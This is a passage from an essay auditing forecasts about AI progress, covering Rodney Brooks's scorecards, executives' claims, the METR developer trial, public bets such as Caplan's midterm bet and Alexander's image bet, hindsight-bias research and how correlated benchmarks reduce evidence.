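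Overall, he thinks the predictions held up well but were a little too optimistic, although many readers had thought him very pessimistic in 2018. For example, he predicted that nobody would demonstrate a robot carrying a parcel from a van into a house before 2025. By January 2026 nobody had, and he doubted that anyone would this decade.

The method's main weakness is that a NET prediction can only be wrong if the event happens before the stated date. Brooks said electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5%, so he was right, but he also calls the date far too optimistic. A forecaster could get an excellent record by saying "no earlier than next year" about everything difficult. Brooks also doesn't give probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for him or tell how surprised he should be by an error.

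Some of his verdicts are also open to dispute. He predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo in San Francisco looked and felt like such a service, eight years early. He put the prediction in a new category, "hemming and hawing", rather than marking himself as too pessimistic, because people still help the cars. The category is for achievements that look like the one he predicted but aren't what people had been promised.

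This is a defensible reading of "driverless", but Brooks doesn't apply it consistently. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a post from mid-2026, he says that services with remote operators will now count as driverless for another prediction, that 50 large US cities won't have driverless taxis before 2028. The looser definition makes that prediction harder to get right, which is to his credit, but he still expects to be right. If he applied the looser definition to the 2032 prediction too, that forecast would be about eight years too late.

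He also predicted that the "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts language models as fulfilling this prediction, though he admits he had no idea they would be what emerged. But in the same scorecard, he describes them as deep neural networks with many more layers, so a strict grader could say that nothing beyond deep learning has emerged.

Brooks seems to grade less in his own favour than in favour of the view that AI has achieved less than people think, and his strictness about AI sometimes lowers his score. He had expected conversational agents that remember long-term context to be in use by 2025, and he now marks this as too optimistic because language models have no lasting memory of their own. Developers had added memory features to their chatbots by then, so another grader might well have marked him on time.

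In the mid-2026 post he also graded seven predictions whose dates were still six to eighteen months away. Some of these verdicts are very likely to hold. For example, Waymo plans to be in ten US cities by the end of 2026 and would have to reach 50 during 2027 to prove him wrong. But he is using one forecast to grade another, which his earlier scorecards mostly avoided.

### Company leaders in 2024 and 2025

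Leaders of AI companies have made bolder claims with shorter deadlines.

| Speaker | Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, of xAI, 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Not reached |
| Sam Altman, of OpenAI, January 2025 | The first AI agents may "join the workforce" and materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | Agents in use, effect on output unclear |
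| Dario Amodei, of Anthropic, March 2025 | AI will be writing 90% of code | Three to six months, so September 2025 at the latest | Not shown for code in general |

The Ledger marks all three as missed. It is an anonymous website that uses two language models to check its verdicts, so it's more useful for finding claims than for settling them. It also aims to grade the "loudest" predictions, which are more likely than most to be too early. It has given verdicts on only five so far, and the only one it marks as correct is the olympiad gold medal of 2025.

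Musk's forecast was clearly too early. Altman's is harder to grade because he said only that this "may" happen, and no outcome can refute that. Companies were already paying a lot for coding agents in 2025, so the capability had partly arrived, but that doesn't show that the agents changed how much those companies produced.

Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant. In October 2025 he said that the 90% figure was already true within Anthropic and at some of the companies it works with. Outsiders can't check this, and even if it's true, it doesn't show that AI writes 90% of code in general. The share of lines AI writes is also a poor measure of the share of the work it does, since people may still decide what to build and correct the AI's code. On the most favourable reading, AI could write most of the code by the deadline at the companies that had adopted it most fully, and other companies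 were slower to use it. Todd's judgement that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic is plausible for Amodei, but not for Musk.

### A slowdown that nobody forecast

In early 2025 METR ran a randomized trial of how much AI helps programmers. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Before the results were known, METR collected forecasts from economists, machine-learning researchers and the developers themselves. The figures below are for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

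| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The 95% range for the measured result runs from 102 to 139 minutes, so AI almost certainly didn't save these developers nearly as much time as the experts expected. The experts were wrong about what existing tools could do, and so were the people using them. They credited AI with a benefit that had not yet arrived, at least for this kind of work, which is the opposite of recognition lag. The developers knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to add, so the result may not apply to programmers in general.

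METR started a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI (range 38% less to 9% more). New recruits took about 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more). METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for this reason, and those were probably the tasks where AI helped most.

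The second trial therefore can't show how large the speed-up was, but it makes the slowdown of early 2025 look temporary. The experts may have been right about the direction but about a year too early. Their forecast of a 38% saving is at the very edge of the range for the returning developers.

### AI as an exception and as a normal technology

AI exceptionalism, the claim that earlier technologies are no guide to AI, can produce forecasts that are too early through an argument like this:

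1. AI will soon be able to do the task.
2. Earlier technologies took decades to spread because people had to reorganise their work around them, but AI is different.
3. Therefore AI will change the work soon after it can do the task.

Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists made sense only if hospitals would quickly hand the whole job to AI, because a new radiologist trains for years and then works for decades. Some forecasts that are still open also depend on fast adoption. Brooks cites the head of a humanoid-robot company who expects the robots to be in 10% of US households by 2030, and points out that no technology has ever spread that fast.

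The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposite view in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They compare AI to electricity, and in a passage quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025) they object to visions of the future that treat it as "akin to a separate species". According to a course page from Aalborg University, they expect AI to be transformative, but gradually, over decades. A review in Jotwell explains that they see both innovation and adoption as slow, messy processes that involve a whole society, and that a company can't speed them up just by buying more chips.

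The normal-technology view can lead forecasters to predict capabilities too late if they rely on the speed of adoption. Hospitals have to change their procedures and satisfy regulators before AI can replace a radiologist, but a model can get a higher score on a mathematics test without any such changes. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this mistake. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that technical capabilities are easier to predict than social effects. They note that AI companions took most observers by surprise, whereas the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections has not materialised.

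Critics doubt that slow adoption makes AI normal. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens argues that even if AI's impacts arrive gradually, it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with past technologies. The objection is a good one because companies might adopt AI slowly while it can do only parts of a job, then much faster once it can do the whole job. Both views predict gradual change in the early years. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) contrasts the essay with *AI 2027* and argues that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet.

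Radiology is the best evidence for the normal-technology view, since radiologists adopted AI as a tool and their numbers grew. Kurzweil's errors also support it. His theory is that the price and performance of computing improve along a predictable exponential curve. Even if he is right, he can't use the curve to predict when people will want to wear computers or make calls in virtual reality, and many of his failed predictions were about what people would do "routinely".

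Driverless cars only partly support Narayanan and Kapoor's account. Waymo's city-by-city expansion is the kind of slow adoption they describe, but the executives were mainly wrong about whether the cars could drive. The METR trial doesn't support either view very well, because the developers had already adopted the tools but found them less useful than expected.

The writer Richard Hanania argues that predictions of rapid improvement in AI have clearly come true, but predictions that it would transform the world have not yet. He finds the lack of disruption puzzling given how good AI has become. But adoption has not been slow by every measure. AI companies' revenue grew much faster than the forecast panels expected, and revenue depends on customers using the product, so a forecast that assumed AI would spread at the usual pace would have been too late. Brooks's prediction that driverless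 taxis would not arrive before 2032 was also too late, if taxis that get remote help count as driverless.

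## Public bets on AI milestones

Much of the argument over Kurzweil's record is about what his predictions meant, and it began only after their dates had passed. Two people who bet on a prediction have a good reason to settle its meaning beforehand, since one of them will have to pay. They agree on the claim, the deadline, the judge and the stake, so the bet is in effect an audit arranged in advance. David Levy's 1968 chess bet is an early example, and bloggers, economists and AI researchers have made many more since 2022.

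The stakes can also put a bound on each side's estimate of the probability. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out a wager on whether US real GDP per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. William MacAskill and two others have staked $60,000 that it will, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and a partner. At those odds, MacAskill's side breaks even if the chance is 20%. If everyone is betting to make money, his side thinks the chance is higher and Moll's side thinks it is lower, but an auditor can't tell whether MacAskill believes it is 25% or 90%. The 20% figure is also correct only if a dollar is worth the same to the winner in either future, which is doubtful when the bet is about explosive growth.

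### An A in economics

In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT a midterm exam from his labour economics course. It scored 31 out of 100, as he reports in *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D*. Caplan thought that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise, and he expected AI to be no different. Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, offered to bet against him. Caplan, in *AI Bet!*, gives the terms:

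- By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses. The AI gets one attempt at each.
- Barnett wins $500 if the AI gets an A or A− on at least five of them. Otherwise Caplan wins $500.
- Caplan grades the exams. Barnett can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who can replace an unfair exam with an earlier one.

About three months later, GPT-4 took the same labour exam and scored 73, an A and the equivalent of fourth place in the class. "Base rates have clearly failed me," Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. He suspected that the training data included his blog post, which had printed the questions with suggested answers, although friends assured him that it didn't. He then tried an exam from a new course, and GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class (Caplan 2023, *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets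 an A*).

Caplan had expected AI to get a C in 2023, a B in 2026, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If an AI has a 50% chance of an A on each of six independent exams, it has a 7/64, or about 11%, chance of getting at least five As. His forecast therefore implied that he had about an 89% chance of winning when he made the bet. After GPT-4 got its first A, nearly six years before 2029, he put his chance of winning at 10–15%. By the same calculation, this implies that he now expected an AI to get an A on about nine exams out of ten.

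The bet requires five As, and only two have been earned. Caplan declined to concede in 2023, so the bet formally runs until 2029. But Barnett can choose any model available by then, so Caplan is very unlikely to win.

Caplan graded the exams himself, which was an obvious risk but seems to have done no harm. He wanted the AI to fail and still gave it an A. One reader complained that GPT-4 had lost marks on a question about basic income for not sharing Caplan's politics, which would have made the test harder for AI. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett had also graded the first exam, imitating Caplan's nitpicky style, and gave it the same grade.

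The choice of exams mattered more. *GPT-4 Fails Economics* reports that in April 2023 GPT-4 scored 4 out of 90 on questions from a second-year course at the University of Rochester. If Caplan had bet on those exams instead, his position would have looked safe for much longer. His bet is better evidence of AI's ability to pass his exams than of its grasp of economics.

### A llama with a bell on its tail

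In 2022 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but when a user asked for lipstick on the fox, it would put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected such problems "to go away with a few months of future research". A commenter called Vitor replied that the problem was much deeper, because drawing exactly what a sentence describes requires an internal model of the world. He thought a true solution might be as hard as general AI.

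They bet $100 on how well an image model could draw five scenes, including a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail and a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. On 1 June 2025, the best image model would get ten attempts at each scene. Alexander would win if, for three of the five scenes, at least one of the ten pictures was correct "in every particular". If they disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would decide.

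In *My Bet*, Alexander explained his confidence by pointing to earlier complaints about language models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had published a list of simple prompts that GPT-2 got wrong. Alexander tried nine of them on a newer model and counted between five and seven correct answers. He expected image models to improve in the same way, without a new kind of design.

Three months into the bet, Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that he had won. He said Google's Imagen had drawn three of the scenes correctly, although he had replaced the people with robots because Imagen refused to draw humans. Readers objected, and the data-labelling company Surge AI asked ten of its raters to check. Only the scene with a cat in a top hat clearly passed. The raters split five to five on the llama scene, partly because the bell looked more like a globe,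 and none thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

The table also shows the later tests, mostly from *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025). The score of four comes from a reader's post, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*.

| Date | Model | Grader | Scenes correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 of 5 |
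| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI | 2 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | A reader | 4 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement | 5 of 5 |

Gwern did have to decide whether the last basketball was red. He accepted it because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

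Alexander won comfortably, but his original forecast was too early. He had expected the problem to go away within a few months, and after 19 months Surge AI still counted only two of the five scenes as successes. Because the bet gave him three years, an auditor who recorded only the winner would miss this error.

The terms were also lenient. In a comment on Marcus's blog, Vitor says he realised shortly after making the bet that counting only the best picture made the AI's job too easy. A model that gets each scene right one time in ten has a 65% chance of drawing it correctly at least once in ten attempts. It would have about a 77% chance of doing this for at least three of the five scenes, which was enough for Alexander to win. The leniency didn't affect the result, because GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly on its first attempt.

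In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepts that Alexander won his bet but denies that AI had mastered the skill. The five prompts had been public for three years, and developers could have trained their models on them. When Marcus asked GPT-4o for a new scene with a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, it failed four times in a row.

He also reports that GPT-4o correctly drew a scene that was not in the bet, a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, so memorised prompts are unlikely to explain the whole result. GPT-4o had probably learned to handle scenes about as complicated as the ones in the bet, but it struggled with stranger or longer ones. Alexander also saw it struggle when he tried a longer prompt. The two of them could have avoided much of this argument if the judge had kept a few extra prompts secret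 until the deadline.

### Eight per cent against sixteen

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky published probabilities for an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but bet no money on their disagreement. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold under the usual time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Christiano later said he would treat the two numbers as exactly 8% and 16%.

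OpenAI and Google reached gold-level scores in July 2025. To see how much this should change somebody's view of the two forecasters, multiply the odds between them by the ratio of their probabilities:

new odds = old odds × (16% / 8%) = old odds × 2

A person who had trusted both equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, and one who had trusted Christiano nine times as much should still favour Christiano by 4.5 to one. Christiano called the factor of two "1 bit of epistemic credit", because a bit is one doubling of the odds. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have moved towards Christiano by a factor of only 1.1 (92% to 84%), or about an eighth of a bit, because both of them expected that outcome.

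A factor of two is modest evidence. It would take seven such results in a row in Yudkowsky's favour to move the odds from even to more than 100 to one. But even if 16% is always the right probability, most of these events won't happen, and each one that doesn't will count against him by an eighth of a bit. He would gain an average of about 0.05 bits per bet, so reaching 100 to one would take more than 130 independent bets of this kind.

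Even the factor of two may be too large for judging whose general view of AI to trust. One commenter suggested 1.05, since neither man had spent much effort on the question they bet on. Christiano largely agreed and moved his remark about doubling Yudkowsky's weight to a footnote. He had never worked on AI for proving theorems, and he described the bet as mostly a test of one intuition about it.

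Yudkowsky's forecast was closer than Christiano's, but both were poor. Yudkowsky's Brier score was 0.71 and Christiano's was 0.85, far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored (lower is better). Yudkowsky gave 16% and Christiano 8%, so both had median dates after 2025, which was too late. Christiano's number was close to the 8.6% that experts gave in the 2022 tournament. Yudkowsky had originally said "at least 16%", and Christiano urged him to name a higher number in advance if he believed one. If Yudkowsky had said 50%, his probability would have been more than six times Christiano's rather than twice.

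Christiano gave only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in at least one of the four contests, and he set out a rule for identifying that problem. He gave gold an 8% chance because AI would get four attempts, and one of the contests might have unusually easy problems. The 2025 contest was roughly such a case. Epoch AI notes that no language model found even the right final answer to the sixth problem, which was the hardest by Christiano's rule. He was wrong about gold, but the 2025 contest gave no reason to doubt his belief that the hardest problems were especially difficult for machines.

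The terms caused little trouble, mainly because Yudkowsky had dealt with one likely dispute beforehand. He and Christiano based the bet on a public challenge that required the AI to be open source, but Yudkowsky specified that only technical capability should count. Traders on the prediction site Manifold still argued over whether a model that passed the 2024 exam after the contest would qualify. According to *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, their market would resolve as soon as either man acknowledged success, which Christiano did.

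Christiano also wrote down that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a very abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. These are conditional estimates, like the biosecurity forecasters', and they are arguably more useful than the bet itself because he can't easily say afterwards that the medal never mattered.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus has a bet of his own with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. At the end of 2024 they agreed on ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Seven are demanding versions of things AI can already partly do:

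- follow the plot of a new film
- answer questions about a new novel
- write short biographies without inventing facts
- learn almost any new video game within hours
- write legal briefs without made-up cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code
- turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

The other three are to write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, and make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, all with little or no human help. Even if AI manages all the others, Brundage needs it to do at least one of these three.

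The bet is still open in late 2026, with about a year to go. AI has made the clearest progress on mathematical proofs, although the task is to convert any published proof, which is different from finding the formally checked results that Cotra cited. The prize-level tasks are much harder to grade. Ten raters couldn't agree about a bell on a llama's tail, and "worthy of a Nobel Prize" is a much vaguer criterion. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result holds up, for example, Brundage could offer it as the discovery. The judges would then have to decide whether a mathematical result counts as a scientific one, and how much the human mathematicians contributed.

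### Who bets, and who can win early

Vitor and Christiano both expected slower progress than occurred, and Caplan very probably did too. Barnett made the same mistake in another bet. In 2022, he and Tamay Besiroglu offered, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, to bet against people who thought dangerously powerful AI might be only three to seven years away. Barnett conceded in March 2023, two months after betting against Caplan that progress would be fast, and Besiroglu conceded that December.

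These losses are weak evidence that experts expect AI milestones later than they arrive. Caplan is an economist, Vitor is an anonymous commenter, and Christiano was betting outside his own field. People also bet only when they are fairly sure someone else is wrong, so bettors are probably more confident than the average expert. Skeptics have also won well-known bets, as Levy did in 1978.

Censoring also affects bets, because the side that expects fast progress can win at any time, while the other side can win only at the deadline. Caplan had nearly lost his bet within three months, but Moll can't win his until the end of 2033. A list of the AI bets decided so far will therefore overrepresent wins for the side that expects fast progress.

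Even a bettor's complete record can mislead, because somebody can win for years by always predicting that new technology will disappoint. Barnett reports that Caplan had won 24 bets in a row before this one. In a post on Econlib, Caplan compares a bet to a tennis match, in which one win only slightly raises the chance that the winner is the better player. He argues that a long run of wins almost certainly shows superior judgement, which is true if the bets are varied and the odds are fair.

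## How knowing the outcome distorts an audit

People who bet write down their terms in advance, but anyone who audits the bet later knows who won. Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge a known outcome as more foreseeable or inevitable than it seemed beforehand. Psychologists have studied it for fifty years, but apparently never with forecasts about AI, so its effect on audits of those forecasts has to be inferred from experiments on other topics.

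### The founding experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the first experiments on hindsight in 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted them in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). He gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The students then estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group learned nothing about the result. The other four groups each read an extra sentence saying that a different one of the outcomes had happened, which was false for three of the groups.

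| Outcome of the war | Average estimate without an outcome | Average estimate after reading that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 comparisons like these, using four events. Being told an outcome made it seem more likely in all 24, by an average of 10.8 percentage points, and roughly doubled its perceived odds. It also changed which facts seemed relevant. The fact that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses got an average relevance rating of 5.8 out of 7 from students who read that the British had won, and 4.1 from those who read that the Gurkhas had won.

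Fischhoff's next two experiments mostly ruled out the explanation that people were sensibly treating the outcome as evidence that it had been fairly likely. He asked 80 students to answer as they would have done without knowing the outcome, and their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. He then asked 94 others to guess the answers of students who hadn't known the outcome, and the guessers who had read an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than the guessers who hadn't. This last task is close to an auditor's, because an auditor has to judge what a forecaster could reasonably have thought at the time.

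In *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974), Fischhoff and Beyth tested whether people remember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students gave probabilities for fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as a meeting with Mao. The researchers later asked them, without warning, to repeat their original probabilities and to reconstruct any they had forgotten. The students then marked which events they thought had happened.

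For events they believed had happened, most students remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had. Errors were mainly in this direction for 67% of students after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. For events they believed had not happened, only 57% mainly remembered giving lower probabilities than they really had, which could be chance.

These errors made the past look less surprising. Students believed that about 10% of the events they had originally given no chance had happened. But they believed that almost none of the events they remembered giving less than a 30% chance had happened.

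### How large is the effect?

Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which they called small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations, with a 95% range of 0.36 to 0.42. The two results nearly agree, because a correlation of 0.17 equals a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations when the two groups are the same size. With a difference of 0.39, a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't.

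Guilbault and colleagues also found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, than for real events. The effect on judgements about AI milestones may therefore be somewhat smaller than their average.

Attempts to replicate the original experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. The successful replication had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. According to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, the same team also replicated a related experiment from 1977, using 608 participants and finding an effect of 0.40.

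In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (2025), Seda and colleagues repeated the second 1975 experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found an effect of only 0.12. In the other, Pinto (2024) also looked at depressive symptoms and reported the result in almost the same words, so the two failures may be one study counted twice. The bias is probably real, but an auditor shouldn't assume it is always strong.

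### Memory, inevitability and blame

Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, divide the bias into three parts: distorted memory of one's own forecast, inevitability (the belief that nothing else could have happened) and foreseeability (the belief that one saw it coming). They say there is still little evidence that these are separate, but the division is useful for an audit because each part would distort a different judgement.

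After AI reaches a milestone, a forecaster who relies on memory will probably recall expecting it sooner than she did, and an audit that accepts her recollection will make late forecasts look less late. This is an inference from the Nixon study. David Levy claimed in 2016 that he had predicted 1997 for chess, though he had also once answered 2014. His claim fits the pattern, but he may just have picked his best forecast. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel already repeats some of its questions, so it could easily test the idea by asking panelists to recall their first answer before they give a new one.

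Knowing that a milestone was reached can make it seem inevitable to an auditor. Roese and Vohs report that the better the story behind an outcome, the more inevitable the outcome seems. A surprising event also comes to seem inevitable, but only if people find an explanation for it. AI progress has a very good story, in which developers used more computation and the models improved. That story seems to explain why ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but it would have explained an arrival in 2024 equally well. No study has measured this effect for AI, though it would be surprising if AI were an exception.

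Auditors blame a forecaster more for missing an outcome that seems foreseeable. Suppose the evidence in 2022 justified a 20% chance that AI would reach some milestone within two years, and a forecaster said 10%. If learning that the milestone was reached doubles the odds an auditor thinks the evidence justified, as learning the result did on average in Fischhoff's first experiment, the auditor will put the justified chance at 33%. The forecast then seems 23 points too low rather than 10, and the forecaster looks careless instead of slightly too cautious.

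People's own accounts don't settle whether an outcome was foreseeable. Roese and Vohs describe research in which people who felt in control of something that went badly said they could not have foreseen it, while bystanders said they had known all along. If the same is true of AI, forecasters who missed a breakthrough will tend to call it unforeseeable and commentators to call it obvious, whatever the evidence at the time.

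Hindsight can distort an auditor's decisions about whether an ambiguous milestone counts, which forecasts to include, and whether an error was reasonable. It doesn't change a Brier score once the auditor has the recorded probability and an agreed outcome.

### Almost right, only early, or unlucky

Forecasters who admit what they said can still defend it. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 political and economic experts over almost two decades and asked many of them about their failures. Experts who had been wrong often said they had been almost right. For example, some who had expected hardliners to keep control of the Soviet Union pointed out that the coup of August 1991 nearly succeeded. Others said they were wrong only about the timing, or that an outside shock had upset a sound forecast.

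Any of these defences can be true. Tetlock's evidence of bias is that experts who had been wrong relied on them heavily, while those who had been right rarely said they had almost been wrong. The defences also helped unsuccessful forecasters keep their original views. When Tetlock gave partial credit for near misses, the gap between better and worse forecasters narrowed but didn't disappear.

A forecaster can fairly call a missed prediction "almost right" if she measures closeness on a scale that existed beforehand and applies it to her successes too. At the 2024 mathematical olympiad, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points and the threshold for gold was 29, so a forecaster who had predicted gold that year missed by one point. The miss was larger under contest conditions, because the systems took up to three days on some problems, far longer than contestants get. If she claims credit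 for 2024, she should also accept that the gold of 2025 was close, since OpenAI's and Google's models scored 35 that year, exactly the threshold.

Saying that a dated forecast was "wrong only on timing" is a weak defence, because the date is most of the claim. Geoffrey Hinton said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. That may be correct, but his five-year deadline was still wrong. The defence is stronger if the forecaster also gives a new date and a wider range, because otherwise they can keep saying "five years" indefinitely without ever admitting an error.

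A shock is a good excuse for a wrong forecast only if it lies outside what the forecaster was supposed to predict. Someone who forecast when AI would write a good school essay can't call ChatGPT an outside shock, since foreseeing such a system was the task. A war that stopped the production of advanced chips would be a much better excuse for predicting a milestone too early, especially if the forecaster had said in advance that the forecast assumed no such disruption. The AI Impacts surveys included a condition of this kind in their question about machines doing every task, which had respondents assume that no major disruption would hold science back.

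### The quotations and benchmarks that survive

An auditor can judge each forecast fairly and still get the wrong error rate if the collection is unrepresentative. Suppose 100 experts each make a forecast, and ten of the forecasts are badly wrong. Later writers quote five of those ten but only one of the other 90, which are less interesting to quote. An auditor who collects the quoted forecasts will find that five out of six were badly wrong, though the true figure is one in ten.

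The direction of the error depends on who collects the forecasts. A writer who wants to show that experts underestimate machines will quote Kasparov's "No way" about a computer beating a grandmaster, and a sceptic will quote Hinton on radiologists. Surveys of a whole group are better evidence than either quotation because they can show how often experts were wrong.

Benchmarks go through a similar selection. Researchers have little use for a test that current systems already pass, so they tend to write or keep problems that those systems fail. This can make a system appear to improve when it hasn't. For example, a model might have a 60% chance of solving each of 500 candidate problems and no chance of solving another 500. If the designers try the model once on each problem and keep the roughly 700 that it fails, its initial score on the new benchmark is zero. If they run the same model again,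 it should score about 17%, because about 200 of the problems they kept are ones it has a 60% chance of solving.

Real designers often reduce this effect by running a model several times. A broader kind of selection is harder to remove. Researchers replace a benchmark when systems score near the top, so forecasters mostly get questions about tests where systems still have plenty of room to improve. A subject where AI is stuck may attract less attention and fewer forecasting questions.

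Because of this selection, late forecasts on popular benchmarks are only weak evidence that forecasts are late for AI in ordinary work. The selection doesn't excuse the very low forecasts for MATH in 2021, though, because the forecasters knew which benchmark they were predicting.

### Did the inventors see it coming?

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argues that people who wait for experts to agree that general AI is close may wait until it is too late. He writes that even insiders have often thought a technology was decades away when it was only a few years off. He cites Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years later. Yudkowsky also cites the physicist Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction but produced one three years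 later.

People remember quotations like these because the forecasts were wrong. Wright's comes from his own recollection in a 1908 speech, though hindsight bias would normally have made him recall a date closer to the truth. Fermi's forecast is less of a failure than it sounds, because he gave the chain reaction a 10% chance, and one in ten events given that chance should happen.

Yudkowsky claims that experts thinking a technology is far away is weak evidence that it is. This could be true even if inventors are sometimes right, but two examples can't establish it. Testing it requires knowing how often insiders say "decades" when a breakthrough is near and how often they say it when one is distant. If the figures were 60% and 95%, hearing experts say "decades" would multiply the odds that the technology is distant by about 1.6 (95/60). That would be weak evidence, as Yudkowsky says, but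 not worthless. If the first figure were 10%, the experts' view would be very informative.

Yudkowsky also describes a better test. At a conference in early 2017, he asked a panel to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. One panelist chose Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", for example, the system has to work out what is too big. The panelist was confident that no system would score 80 to 90% on them by then. Yudkowsky published this answer before the deadline, so it can't have been recorded merely because it proved wrong.

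The panelist was right, but narrowly. Sakaguchi and colleagues' *WinoGrande* reported a score of 90% in late 2019, less than a year after the deadline. A single forecast can't settle the argument, but someone could test it by asking many insiders for such statements and grading all of them.

Chess is a counterexample. In 1989 Feng-hsiung Hsu expected a computer champion by 1994, but his team's machine didn't win until 1997, so the person closest to the breakthrough expected it slightly too soon. Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason not to treat experts' doubts as proof that a breakthrough is far away, but his examples don't show that insiders usually recognise breakthroughs late.

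### Four benchmarks that count as about one

Even a complete set of forecasts can contain much less evidence than it seems to, because one advance can settle many questions at once. Write n for the number of questions, r for the average correlation between their forecast errors and σ for the standard deviation of a single error. The variance of the average error is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With independent questions it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative:

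effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Four benchmarks whose errors have a correlation of r = 0.7 are equivalent to 4/3.1, or about 1.3, independent benchmarks. If the error on a single benchmark has a standard deviation of four years, the average of all four has a standard error of three and a half years, compared with two years if they were independent. That is only slightly better than using one benchmark.

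| Questions | Effective number if r = 0.1 | If r = 0.3 | If r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 32 | 7.8 | 3.1 | 1.4 |

The effective number of benchmarks cannot exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between them, so at r = 0.7 even a thousand benchmarks would count as fewer than one and a half. An auditor can get more evidence from questions about different things, such as laundry robots, theorem proving and company revenue. Four questions with a correlation of 0.1 count for more than twice as much as 32 with a correlation of 0.7.

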